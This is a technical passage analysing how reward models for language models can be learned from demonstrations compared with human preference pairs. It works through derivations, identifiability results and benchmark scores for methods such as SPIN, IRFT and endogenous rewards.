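A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement, and half produced scores about as good as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

Demonstrations improved the reward mostly indirectly, by taking the agent to parts of the game it would not have found by itself, which gave the annotator more varied clips to compare. In Montezuma's Revenge, more comparisons could not replace demonstrations, because an agent that makes no progress produces no clips worth comparing. Language models already get this kind of help from pretraining and SFT, so the large gains in these games are weak evidence that demonstrations should also train a language model's reward.

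Some of the Atari runs used demonstrations to train the reward model. The team paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of human play and automatically labelled the human clip as better. This added two pairs for every pair the annotator judged at the start. In Private Eye, training on preferences made the agent play much worse unless the team added these automatic labels. AIHF treats demonstrations in much the same way.

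### Demonstrations and comparisons in equal numbers

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards learned from six kinds of simulated feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, under similar conditions. The ten environments were six walking or swimming robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. Each kind of feedback had a dataset of 10,000 items, mostly based on segments of up to 50 steps. The team fitted a reward to each dataset, used that reward to train agents and measured how well the agents performed.

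When feedback was error-free, the different kinds performed comparably overall, and none was best in every task. Scores or comparisons for groups of similar situations generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best in the swimming task. So a reward learned from demonstrations is not necessarily worse than one learned from the same number of comparisons.

The demonstrations in this study were unusually good, however, because they came from the best of several expert agents trained on the true reward. The reward model learned by comparing them with random behaviour, which worked better than comparing them with other imperfect play. Random text would be a much less useful comparison for a language model, since almost any fluent answer is better than random tokens.

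Equal numbers of demonstrations and preference pairs also don't take equal effort to collect. A person can compare two short clips of a simulated robot in a few seconds, but demonstrating the movement requires the skill to control the robot. The experiments with AIHF don't compare the two kinds of data at equal effort either.

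## What a reward learned from demonstrations can recover in principle

Demonstration-only training and the joint method both assume that the reward which best explains the demonstrations also ranks other responses as people would. We can check part of this assumption mathematically by working out which reward the training would reach with unlimited demonstrations and a network that can represent any function.

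### The log ratio

Suppose a reward model trains on pairs of a demonstration y, from the distribution π_D, and a response ỹ from a fixed model π₀. The loss is the usual logistic one, −log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ)). Take two particular responses to one prompt, a and b. Training meets them with a as the demonstration and b as the model's response with probability π_D(a)π₀(b), and the other way round with probability π_D(b)π₀(a). If d is the reward of a minus the reward of b, their contribution to the average loss is

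$$-\pi_D(a)\,\pi_0(b)\log\sigma(d)\;-\;\pi_D(b)\,\pi_0(a)\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest when σ(d) equals the share of these encounters in which a is the demonstration:

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{\pi_D(a)\,\pi_0(b)}{\pi_D(a)\,\pi_0(b)+\pi_D(b)\,\pi_0(a)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \log\frac{\pi_D(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_D(b)}{\pi_0(b)}$$

A single function meets this condition for every pair of responses at once:

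$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term c(x) can be anything that depends only on the prompt.

Chen, Deng and colleagues' theorem on the exact minimum of SPIN's loss leads to the same result. Rearranging it gives the new model's implicit reward, measured against the previous model, as this log ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) reach the same result in *InverseRLignment* with a discriminator that classifies single responses. Their reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals the log ratio with c(x) = 0 when the discriminator is optimal, D = π_D/(π_D + π₀).

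The result requires the logistic loss, because a reward trained against a fixed model to maximise the plain difference in scores can keep increasing that difference without limit.

A response therefore scores highly if demonstrators write it more often than the fixed model does. If they write one response twice as often as the model does and another just as often as the model does, the first scores 0.69 higher. The scores are evidence of quality only if demonstrators choose their words in a particular way.

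### What demonstrators would have to be like

The log ratio ranks responses correctly if demonstrators pick them in proportion to a reference probability times an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_D(y\mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r^*(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here r* is the reward that describes people's actual preferences. If the fixed model is this reference, the log ratio equals r*/β plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Li and colleagues build this form into their method. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) do the same in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, where they describe demonstrations as containing implicit preferences.

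As a picture of a person writing, this is not unreasonable. People have habitual ways of answering and depart from them when a better answer is worth the effort, and β says how much improvement it takes. But the reference is then the person's own habit, whereas training uses a language model. If the two differ, the learned reward is

$$\log\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a prompt-only term}$$

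The middle term rewards whatever the person habitually writes more often than the model does, whether good or bad. It also leads a discriminator to reward features that reveal a text's source.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) assume that the chance of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward alone, with no reference distribution. They derive this rule as the most random way to choose while accepting an average reward slightly below the best available. If demonstrators behave this way, their log probability ranks responses by reward, and dividing by a reference would spoil the ranking. The raw log-probability gap and the implicit-reward gap therefore correspond to different theories of how people write.

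For a demonstration, the set of options is everything the person could have written, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner who guesses this set wrongly may infer a worse reward. For text, "every possible string" is a bad guess. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about e⁵⁴¹ strings of 50 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. With β = 1, a demonstrator would usually write a sensible answer only if sensible answers outscored gibberish by hundreds of points, whereas a lead of only 5 points makes a labeller's choice between two answers 99% certain. Using a reference model avoids this problem because it gives gibberish almost no probability to begin with, but it also affects how the sensible answers rank against each other.

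### A ranking that comes out wrong

Suppose there are three possible answers to the question about sleep. A gives specific advice, B is vague, and C recommends a double dose of sleeping pills. People prefer A to B and B to C. The probabilities are made up:

| | Reference | Demonstrator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (specific) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.00 |
| B (vague) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| C (dangerous) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

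This demonstrator is clearly better than the reference, since it replaces some vague answers with specific ones and makes nothing worse. Yet the ratio ranks the answers A, C, B, which puts the dangerous answer above the vague one. The demonstrator's probabilities rank them B, A, C, which puts the vague answer above the specific one. Each ranking gets the other two pairs right. Changing β corrects neither ranking, because it only rescales the scores.

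The ratio goes wrong because probabilities sum to one. When demonstrators write A more often, they must write something else less often, and here that is B. They make the mistake in C as often as the reference does. The ratio therefore lowers the score of B, an acceptable answer, because a better substitute exists, but doesn't lower the score of C, a bad answer.

If the true rewards were 1, 0.5 and 0 and β were 1, a demonstrator who fitted the premise would write the three answers with probabilities 0.16, 0.78 and 0.06. The premise requires people to avoid every kind of bad answer to the degree that it is bad, including mistakes they don't recognize.

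The same demonstrator would fit those rewards perfectly if the reference probabilities were 0.12, 0.71 and 0.17. These are close to the ones in the table, so a modest error in the reference is enough to reverse a ranking. For any demonstrator and any reward, a reference proportional to π_D exp(−r/β) makes the two consistent, so demonstrations alone can't show that the premise holds for the learned reward. But if labellers choose B over C more than half the time, no value of β makes the premise consistent with the probabilities in the table, so labelled pairs can show that the premise fails.

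The premise is also doubtful for more general reasons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that human demonstrations are rarely optimal and rarely follow the exponential rule either. One cause is limited skill. A reward inferred from how often people write something would tend to give low scores to text they lack the skill to write, such as the model-written summaries that labellers preferred to human ones in the work of Stiennon and colleagues.

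### What each kind of data can identify

Even when people behave exactly as assumed, several rewards may fit the same data. Skalse and colleagues worked out which ones, for many kinds of data, by asking which changes to a reward would leave unlimited data unchanged. Their setting is general, with many steps and random events. For responses to a single prompt, where adding a token always has the same effect, their results simplify to this:

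| Data | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always gives a best response | Which responses are best |
| Demonstrations that follow the exponential rule | All reward differences |
| Comparisons without errors | The order of the responses |
| Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model | All reward differences |

One ambiguity they study is potential shaping, which adjusts each step's reward based on how promising the text looks before and after that step. Over a whole response, these adjustments cancel except for a term that depends only on the prompt, so they can't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. The exponential rule in their analysis has no reference model, but adding a known one doesn't change what can be recovered, because the learner can subtract its contribution. The learner needs to know β to recover the size of reward differences,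 but not to rank responses.

Demonstrations therefore need not be more ambiguous than comparisons. If demonstrators and annotators each follow the rule assumed for them, both kinds of data determine the same reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Comparisons could reveal more only if they paired responses to different prompts, as they can in the analysis of Skalse and colleagues, because they would then also determine how rewards for different prompts relate.

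Data from people who never make mistakes is less informative. In the earlier example with three responses, a demonstrator who always gave the specific answer would leave the vague and dangerous ones tied. A demonstrator who occasionally writes the vague answer, and more rarely the dangerous one, reveals how those two compare. Similarly, labellers who never make mistakes show only the order of the options, whereas Skalse and colleagues point out that the rate of errors reveals how far apart two options are. This depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

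Most language-model datasets can't supply such frequencies directly because they typically have one demonstration per prompt. A single demonstration doesn't show how often the writer would have given another answer or how bad that answer would have been, so the network has to infer both from demonstrations for other prompts.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data narrows the set of possible rewards when each rules out some rewards that the other doesn't. But they find that, within a fixed environment, most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities about the reward. If the joint method improves a language model's reward, the improvement more likely comes from having more data or from labellers and demonstrators making different kinds of mistakes.

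Labelled pairs have a clear advantage here because the reward they recover doesn't depend on the source of the responses. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when σ(d) equals the share of labellers who choose a. How often the pair appears only changes its weight in the total loss. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, labellers would choose A over B 62% of the time, B over C 62% and A over C 73%. A reward model trained on these choices would recover the order A, B, C even if the model that wrote the responses produced B 80% of the time, as long as the pairs linked all three answers. In demonstration-only training, the model's probabilities are part of the reward.

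The Bradley–Terry model also rests on an assumption about people, and if labellers favour long answers, the learned reward will be biased toward them. But the assumption is about how people choose between two answers they can see, which is easier to defend than an assumption about how a person chooses among everything they could have written.

### Limited data

The amount of data also matters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed both cases for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. Leaving out constants, the errors in the weights are with high probability at most

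$$\text{pairs: } \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{demonstrations: } M\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of pairs or demonstrations, M is the largest number of possible responses to any prompt and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If the number of possible responses doubles, keeping the same guarantee takes four times as many demonstrations. For text M is astronomical, so the guarantee is worthless.

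Learning from demonstrations may not need that much data, because these are only upper limits on the error, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could reduce the dependence on M. Their analysis also has no reference model to rule out gibberish. The guarantee for pairs covers only the features on which the compared responses differ. They construct a case where always picking the response with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, however many pairs there are, because the data hardly cover some responses. A cautious version that lowers the scores of poorly covered responses does much better.

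Zeng, Liu and colleagues prove a more reassuring bound for demonstrations, but on a different quantity, the gap between the likelihood computed from n demonstrations and the one that unlimited demonstrations would give. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference never gives a response a log probability below −500, then with 10,000 demonstrations the gap is at most about 6.8 with 95% confidence. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of n and doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. Even if the gap is small, the reward may not match what people want, because the premise about demonstrators could be wrong.

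### A reward that vanishes when training succeeds

So far the model that supplies the contrasting responses has been fixed. In adversarial training, the learner keeps refitting a discriminator against the current policy, so the denominator in the log ratio becomes π_t, the policy at step t. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, the ratio is 1 for every response, and all responses get the same reward. This follows from Sun and van der Schaar's formula, in which the discriminator would then output ½ for every response, although they don't draw this conclusion when discussing it.

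With the three answers about sleep, a fully refitted reward would change like this as the policy improves (with the prompt-only term set to zero):

| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 (reference) | 0.69 | −0.13 | 0 | A, C, B |
| 0.15, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0 | A, C, B |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 (demonstrator) | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
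| 0.25, 0.65, 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.07 | 0 | B, C, A |

In the last row, the policy has overshot and writes the specific answer more often than the demonstrator does, so the refitted reward now ranks that answer last. This helps steer the policy back, but the same reward would be bad for scoring other text. A fully refitted reward describes the policy's remaining errors, which may have little to do with response quality.

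Maximum-likelihood IRL behaves differently because the KL penalty stays tied to the original reference. If the reward became constant, the optimal policy would return to that reference. To hold the policy at the demonstrators' distribution, the reward has to remain β log(π_D/π_ref) plus a prompt-only term. With β = 1, the reward therefore keeps the values in the first row of the table, even though the gradient goes to zero once demonstrations and policy samples have the same distribution. This too is a deduction from the optimality formula, and it assumes that the lower-level problem is solved exactly.

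SPIN falls between the two. Each iteration uses the previous model as the reference, so the implicit reward for that iteration vanishes as the models stop changing. But with a constant β, the rewards from successive iterations add up to a simple total:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

A researcher who scores responses with the final SPIN model should therefore compare it with the model from before the first iteration, because comparing it with the model from the previous iteration could make a useful reward look uninformative.

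### Where an advantage over SFT can come from

With unlimited data and flexible models, IRL has no advantage over SFT, because both methods recover the demonstrators' distribution. The upper level of the IRL problem maximises the same likelihood as SFT. IRL also requires the policy to be optimal for some reward, but every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so this requirement excludes nothing as long as the reference gives each demonstrated response some probability.

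SFT and IRL also learn the same reward in the ideal case, because once SFT has reached π_D, its implicit reward is β log(π_D/π_ref), which is what IRL learns. In that case, IRL's reward separates chosen from rejected responses no better than the implicit reward of an ordinary fine-tuned model, so any advantage it has in practice must come from the limits of real training.

One such limit is a cap on the reward. In the earlier three-response example, the cap kept some probability on the undemonstrated responses. Restricting the reward to a few features has a similar effect, because the policy then matches the demonstrators on those features and otherwise stays as close as possible to the reference. This helps if the features are the ones people care about. It could also require less data, since learning that people prefer specific advice may take far fewer examples than learning to word every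 answer as a demonstrator would.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues offer two tentative reasons why training with a reward learned from preference data beats SFT. The reward model may generalise better, and the policy learns from text it wrote itself. Both reasons could also apply to rewards learned only from demonstrations, and would matter only because demonstrations are limited.

When a policy can't match the demonstrators exactly, the direction of the KL divergence affects which compromise training produces. Suppose demonstrators answer with a list 49% of the time, in prose 49% of the time, and with a muddle of both 2% of the time. A weak model can represent only two policies. The even policy gives each kind of answer a probability of a third, and the list policy gives lists 98% and the remaining kinds 1% each. SFT minimises the divergence from the demonstrators to the policy, which is 0.32 for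 the even policy and 1.58 for the list policy. It would therefore produce the even policy, and a third of the answers would be muddled. Adversarial training minimises the divergence from the policy to the demonstrators, which is 0.68 for the even policy and 0.63 for the list policy, so it would produce the list policy. Sun and van der Schaar describe SFT as covering all of the demonstrators' behaviour and the reverse divergence as concentrating on its most common forms.

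Li and colleagues' method measures fit to the demonstrations in the same direction as SFT. It uses the opposite direction only at the lower level, where it fits a limited policy as closely as possible to the optimal policy for the current reward.

None of these advantages involves new information about what people want. Nobody has judged the model's own answers, which only supply the baseline in the denominator of the ratio. Li and colleagues measured a 13-point gap in accuracy between the implicit rewards of SFT and IRFT. In the ideal case, that gap would disappear if both runs used the same reference and demonstrations. Its size suggests that at least one run stopped far from the ideal case, so theory alone can't predict how well a reward from an actual training run will rank responses.

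## How accurately demonstration-only rewards rank human-labelled pairs

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained separate reward models on demonstrations and used them directly to score held-out pairs. Li and colleagues did not report such a test for RFT, and the best accuracy they reported for a demonstration-only reward was 55.6%, from IRFT's implicit reward on UltraFeedback. The newer reward models are much more accurate on average, and come close to a preference-trained model of the same size, but they fail on one whole category of pairs.

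### Refitting the reward after each round

The method keeps the two levels of RFT, but it runs more than one cycle and changes the loss. A round of the experiments goes as follows:

1. The current policy answers the prompts in the demonstration set.
2. The researchers pair each answer with the demonstration for the same prompt, and label the demonstration as better.
3. They train a reward model on these synthetic pairs, starting from the SFT model.
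4. They train the policy on the new reward, with a KL penalty.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry loss, whereas RFT uses the plain difference in scores. The log-ratio result therefore implies that the ideal reward in each round is log(π_D/π_k) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π_k is the current policy. The second round's reward should then reflect the remaining differences between the demonstrators and a policy that has already improved.

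For dialogue, step 4 uses an online form of DPO. The policy generates 32 answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. A reward model trained only on demonstrations therefore replaces the labeller in this step.

### Summaries with human labels

In one of their two experiments, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts, then alternated between training the reward model and training the policy. They tested the one-billion-parameter reward model on human-labelled comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, none of which it had trained on. Its agreement with the labellers rose over successive rounds.

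These accuracies appear only in a chart, and the experiment doesn't include a reward model of the same size trained on human comparisons. It therefore shows that repeated rounds help, but not how much they narrow the gap with a preference-trained reward model. In the original project, rankings by an SFT model's log probability matched labellers' choices 9 to 19 percentage points less often than the reward model's rankings did. The demonstrations in the new experiment also came from a model trained on human comparisons, so they may have passed some of the labellers' preferences on to the reward model.

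### RewardBench scores for a 7B model

The dialogue experiment has detailed results. Zeng and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, used UltraChat dialogues as demonstrations, and tested on RewardBench, where guessing gets 50%. They also scored the starting model and the implicit reward of SPIN:

| Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
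|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 55.9% |
| SPIN, round 1 | 31.0% | 55.7% | 61.7% | 26.8% | 43.8% |
| SPIN, round 2 | 22.4% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 38.9% |
| Demonstration-only reward, round 1 | 83.4% | 58.6% | 50.2% | 81.7% | 68.5% |
| Demonstration-only reward, round 2 | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

After two rounds, the average is 14 points above the starting model's, and nearly all of that gain came in the first round. The second round added 6 points on Reasoning, well outside sampling error, while the changes on Chat and Chat Hard are small enough to be chance. Once a policy matches its demonstrators, a reward refitted to it should no longer be able to rank responses, but two rounds were evidently too few to show this.

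RewardBench labels most pairs by how they were constructed, such as a working function paired with a broken one. These scores therefore measure agreement with the benchmark's builders about which answer is better, and only indirectly measure agreement with people's votes.

Recognising the source of its demonstrations would help a discriminator most on the Chat pairs. OpenAI models generated the UltraChat dialogues, and many Chat pairs set a response from GPT-4 Turbo against one from a much weaker model. A reward that had learned only to favour the style of OpenAI's models over that of a small open model would do well on these pairs. The experiment does not control for this, for example by including pairs in which both responses come from the same model.

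That explanation works less well for Reasoning. In the mathematics pairs, a person wrote the chosen solution and a model wrote the rejected one, so favouring OpenAI's style would not help and might hurt. Even if some other shortcut let the reward rank every mathematics pair correctly, it would still have to get at least three quarters of the code pairs right to reach 87.9% for the category, whether mathematics and code count equally or in proportion to their numbers. Working and faulty code in these pairs often differ by a token or two, so there is little difference in style for the reward to use.

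It is less clear how much of this ability came from the demonstrations. The starting model already scored 74% on Reasoning, and a model trained on a lot of code usually assigns a bug lower probability than the correct token. Adding UltraChat demonstrations to preference pairs in the joint method also raised the Reasoning score, but no others. Reasoning scores therefore rose with demonstrations in two experiments that trained the reward differently, although both used Mistral-7B and neither paper explains the gain.

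### The failure on Safety

On Safety, the demonstration-only reward ranks 48.9% of pairs correctly, plus or minus about 4 points, which is no better than chance. The starting model scored 62.2%. Zeng and colleagues do not comment on the drop.

Part of the explanation may be that a scorer can get close to the starting model's 62% without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. In Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, the refusal is the chosen response in 490 of the 740 Safety pairs and the rejected response in the other 250. A scorer that always preferred the refusal would therefore get 66%, and one that always preferred the answer would get 34%.

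Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they obtained scores from the starting model. If they used its log probabilities, we would expect it to favour refusals, which are short and use stock phrases. It would also favour short answers in general, which fits its poor score on Chat, where the better response is often the longer one. If they attached an untrained output layer, the 62% is largely due to chance in that layer's random weights. In either case, training may have removed only a bias that happened to suit the benchmark, and no knowledge of safety.

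Training may have put nothing better in its place because a reward learned by contrast changes only for features that demonstrations have more or less often than policy samples. UltraChat is a collection of general conversations in which an assistant mostly gives people what they ask for. If few of the prompts are dangerous, or if the policy refuses them as often as the demonstrator does, training doesn't raise the reward for refusing. Meanwhile, the reward for detailed, cooperative answers goes up everywhere, including on requests that call for a refusal. Such a reward would do well on the 250 harmless requests and badly on the 490 dangerous ones. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the two groups, which would be needed to check this.

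If the explanation is right, more dialogues of the same kind will not help. The demonstrations would have to include dangerous requests that the demonstrator refuses but the policy answers, and harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the policy wrongly refuses. Preference pairs also need to cover both kinds of request, but a labeller can compare any response that refuses with any that answers, whichever one the current policy tends to write.

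### Preference-trained rewards of the same size

Zeng and colleagues did not train a reward model on preference pairs for comparison. The closest comparison is the pairs-only reward from the work on the joint method, by several of the same researchers. Both rewards started from Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat. The pairs-only reward, trained on UltraFeedback, averaged 71.2% on RewardBench, compared with 69.8% for the demonstration-only reward.

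A difference of 1.4 points in the average is within sampling error. The category scores are another matter:

| | Demonstrations only | Preference pairs only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.6% | 95.1% | −15.5 |
| Chat Hard | 62.7% | 56.6% | +6.1 |
| Safety | 48.9% | 63.7% | −14.8 |
| Reasoning | 87.9% | 69.2% | +18.7 |
| Average | 69.8% | 71.2% | −1.4 |

The two rewards have similar overall averages because the demonstration-only reward does better on Reasoning. Averaged over the other three categories, it gets 63.8% and the preference-trained reward gets 71.8%. A developer who wants a reward for ordinary conversation would therefore lose about 8 points by training without preference pairs, though one who wants to rank code might prefer the demonstration-only reward.

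The preference-trained reward's 63.7% on Safety is weak, since always preferring refusals would score slightly higher. When the same researchers added UltraChat demonstrations to the pairs, Safety was nearly unchanged at 64.0%. Contrast with UltraChat therefore does not always lower the Safety score, but it seems to when there are no labelled pairs to constrain the reward.

The comparison draws on two papers with different training runs and possibly different settings, which can affect scores. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *GRAM* (2025) reports a gain of 11.0 points on RewardBench over a standard reward model with the same base, using a method that also trains on unlabelled data. Compared with a difference that large, a 1.4-point gap between two separately tuned models means very little. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so this compares demonstrations written by one set of OpenAI models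 with judgements made by another. It does not show how either would perform against a 7B reward model trained on the same amount of human labelling.

Stronger preference-trained models lead by much more, mostly outside Reasoning. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists SteerLM-RM 70B, a reward model with ten times as many parameters, at 88.8% on average. It scores 90.6% on Reasoning, only 3 points above the demonstration-only reward, but leads by 18 points on Chat Hard and 44 on Safety. Size alone does not explain the lead, since the smallest Skywork model, trained on far more data, scored 85.2%.

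### Why SPIN's implicit reward scores so badly

SPIN trains on nearly the same contrast between demonstrations and policy samples, yet its implicit reward is 31 points less accurate than the explicit one. Its 38.9% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means it usually scores the rejected response higher. Reversing every ranking would raise average accuracy to 61.1%, with 78% on Chat and 71% on Reasoning.

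The choice of reference model may be part of the reason, since Zeng and colleagues don't state whether they compared the second-round model with the original or the previous one. But those are the same model in the first round, when SPIN already scored 43.8%.

Other implicit rewards also rank chat pairs poorly. The DPO model in the joint-method experiments scored 37.4% on Chat despite training on labelled pairs, and the implicit rewards of SFT and SPIN both ranked about 43% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly in tests by Li and colleagues. Length may again be the cause, since implicit rewards add up over tokens, while an explicit reward model outputs a single number that need not grow or shrink with length.

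No experiment here isolates that cause, but implicit rewards are known to generalise poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) measures this generalisation by accuracy on preference data unseen in training. For demonstrations, the results suggest that the form of the reward matters at least as much as the contrast it learns from. In the Mistral experiments, switching from an implicit to an explicit reward gained far more than the 13 points that separated IRFT from SFT.

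### Ranking accuracy of fine-tuned models

A developer could also skip the reward altogether and rank responses by how probable an SFT model finds them. Chen and colleagues measured how well this works for 14 open models, using a random sample of 1,000 examples from each dataset. Three of the models are successive stages of one training sequence, from the pretrained Mistral-7B, through SFT, to DPO on preference pairs:

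| Model | Anthropic-HH, raw | per token | SHP, raw | per token | AlpacaFarm, raw | per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (pretrained) | 45.8% | 52.9% | 23.9% | 44.3% | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| Zephyr-7B-SFT | 46.2% | 49.5% | 23.5% | 43.9% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 23.4% | 42.5% | 42.1% | 54.3% |

People supplied the preferences in all three datasets. Each pair in SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) is two Reddit replies, and the preferred one has more votes despite being posted later. The figures for Anthropic-HH and SHP come from the test splits, and those for AlpacaFarm exclude ties.

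Raw log probability ranks the pairs incorrectly more often than correctly on every dataset in the table, and correcting for length brings its accuracy roughly to chance. The three rows are nearly identical, so neither SFT nor DPO taught the model to rank these pairs. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen responses and saw no significant rise in ranking accuracy. They find this unsurprising because the model learns nothing about how good the chosen response is relative to the rejected one.

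Li and colleagues measured their log-probability gaps with Pythia-1.4B on Anthropic-HH. Chen and colleagues found that this model, before any fine-tuning, ranks 46.2% of the test pairs correctly by raw log probability. The negative average gap after SFT is therefore roughly where the model began, while RFT and IRFT changed the gap.

An example from the Anthropic-HH training split shows how far length can pull a ranking. A user who has asked about VPN services says that they will look one up on a review site. The chosen reply is a long paragraph of advice about comparing providers, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." Under a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, the log probability of the short reply is 457.6 higher. No plausible amount of preference training will overturn that. If a share q of labellers prefers the chosen response, perfect training with DPO or with reinforcement learning gives

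$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β = 0.1 and three in four labellers prefer the chosen response, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which can offset a gap of 11 in log probability. Offsetting a gap of 457.6 would require fewer than one labeller in 10¹⁹ to disagree.

Most pairs are less extreme, and the failure to rank them correctly comes from imperfect training. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranks 42% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by raw log probability. Chen and colleagues calculate that with perfect training it would rank between 90% and 100% correctly, depending on β.

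The models do well on only one dataset, which is synthetic. Zephyr-7B-SFT ranks 94% of its pairs correctly with per-token scores, and the pretrained Mistral-7B ranks 93.5%. Models wrote both responses in each pair, and the chosen ones are probably so much more fluent that any language model can distinguish them. On UltraFeedback, a model has to put four responses in exactly the right order, which guessing would achieve 4.2% of the time. Zephyr-7B-SFT does so 2.7% of the time with per-token scores and 1.5% with raw scores.

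An SFT model's own probabilities are a poor reward for ranking human-labelled pairs, but they are about as poor after preference training. Low ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence against demonstrations as a source of rewards. It mostly shows that the probability of a response is a poor measure of its quality.

### Rewards read from a model's own logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model, which can be extracted without further training. They call it the endogenous reward, and treat the whole training text as demonstrations.

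At each position, a language model computes a number for every possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Write f(s, a) for the logit of token a after the text s, and α for the temperature, which controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest logit. A summary of all the logits at one position is

$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

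Next-token training maximises the same likelihood as a form of IRL that works from recorded text alone. In that form, f(s, a) stands for the total reward to expect after choosing token a, and the reward for the token itself is what remains after subtracting the value of the text that follows:

$$\hat r(s_h,a_h) = f(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1}) = \alpha\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1})$$

Over a complete response the V terms cancel in pairs, except for one that depends only on the prompt, and the total is

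$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

This reward ranks two responses to the same prompt exactly as raw log probability does. In tests by Chen and colleagues, raw log probability ranked fewer than half of the human-labelled pairs correctly.

The theory still offers a guarantee. If the writers of the training text choose each token with probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward to come, then the preference probabilities computed from the model differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2. Here H is the length of the responses, and ε is the model's largest error in the log probability of any token in any context. With α = 1 and responses of 400 tokens, this bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.005, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also notes that the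 proof assumes the training data are near-optimal demonstrations. Text collected from the web often isn't. For example, a common misconception is more probable than its correction if more people have written it down.

In their experiments, Li, Xu and colleagues do not use the plain total. They multiply the reward of the h-th token by a weight, which on RM-Bench is

$$w_h = \max\big(0.93^{\,h-1},\; 0.03\big)$$

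The weight falls below one half at the eleventh token and reaches its floor at the fiftieth. This removes much of the penalty on length, since a 400-token response has only 1.6 times the total weight of a 100-token one. It also makes the score depend heavily on how a response opens, because the first ten tokens of a 400-token response carry about 30% of the total weight.

The weights break the link with the theory because they make the score depend partly on numbers that training leaves arbitrary. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes V there but leaves every probability the same, so next-token training does not determine these constants. They cancel in the plain total, but not when the weights are unequal. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, avoids this problem in one of its baselines by applying the same discount of 0.93 to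 the log probabilities and leaving out the V terms.

With these weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored as follows on RM-Bench, next to a preference-trained model of similar size:

| | Endogenous reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7% | 69.5% | +15.2 |
| Math | 56.7% | 60.6% | −3.9 |
| Code | 53.2% | 54.5% | −1.3 |
| Safety | 91.2% | 95.7% | −4.5 |
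| Easy | 86.9% | 89.0% | −2.1 |
| Normal | 74.4% | 74.7% | −0.3 |
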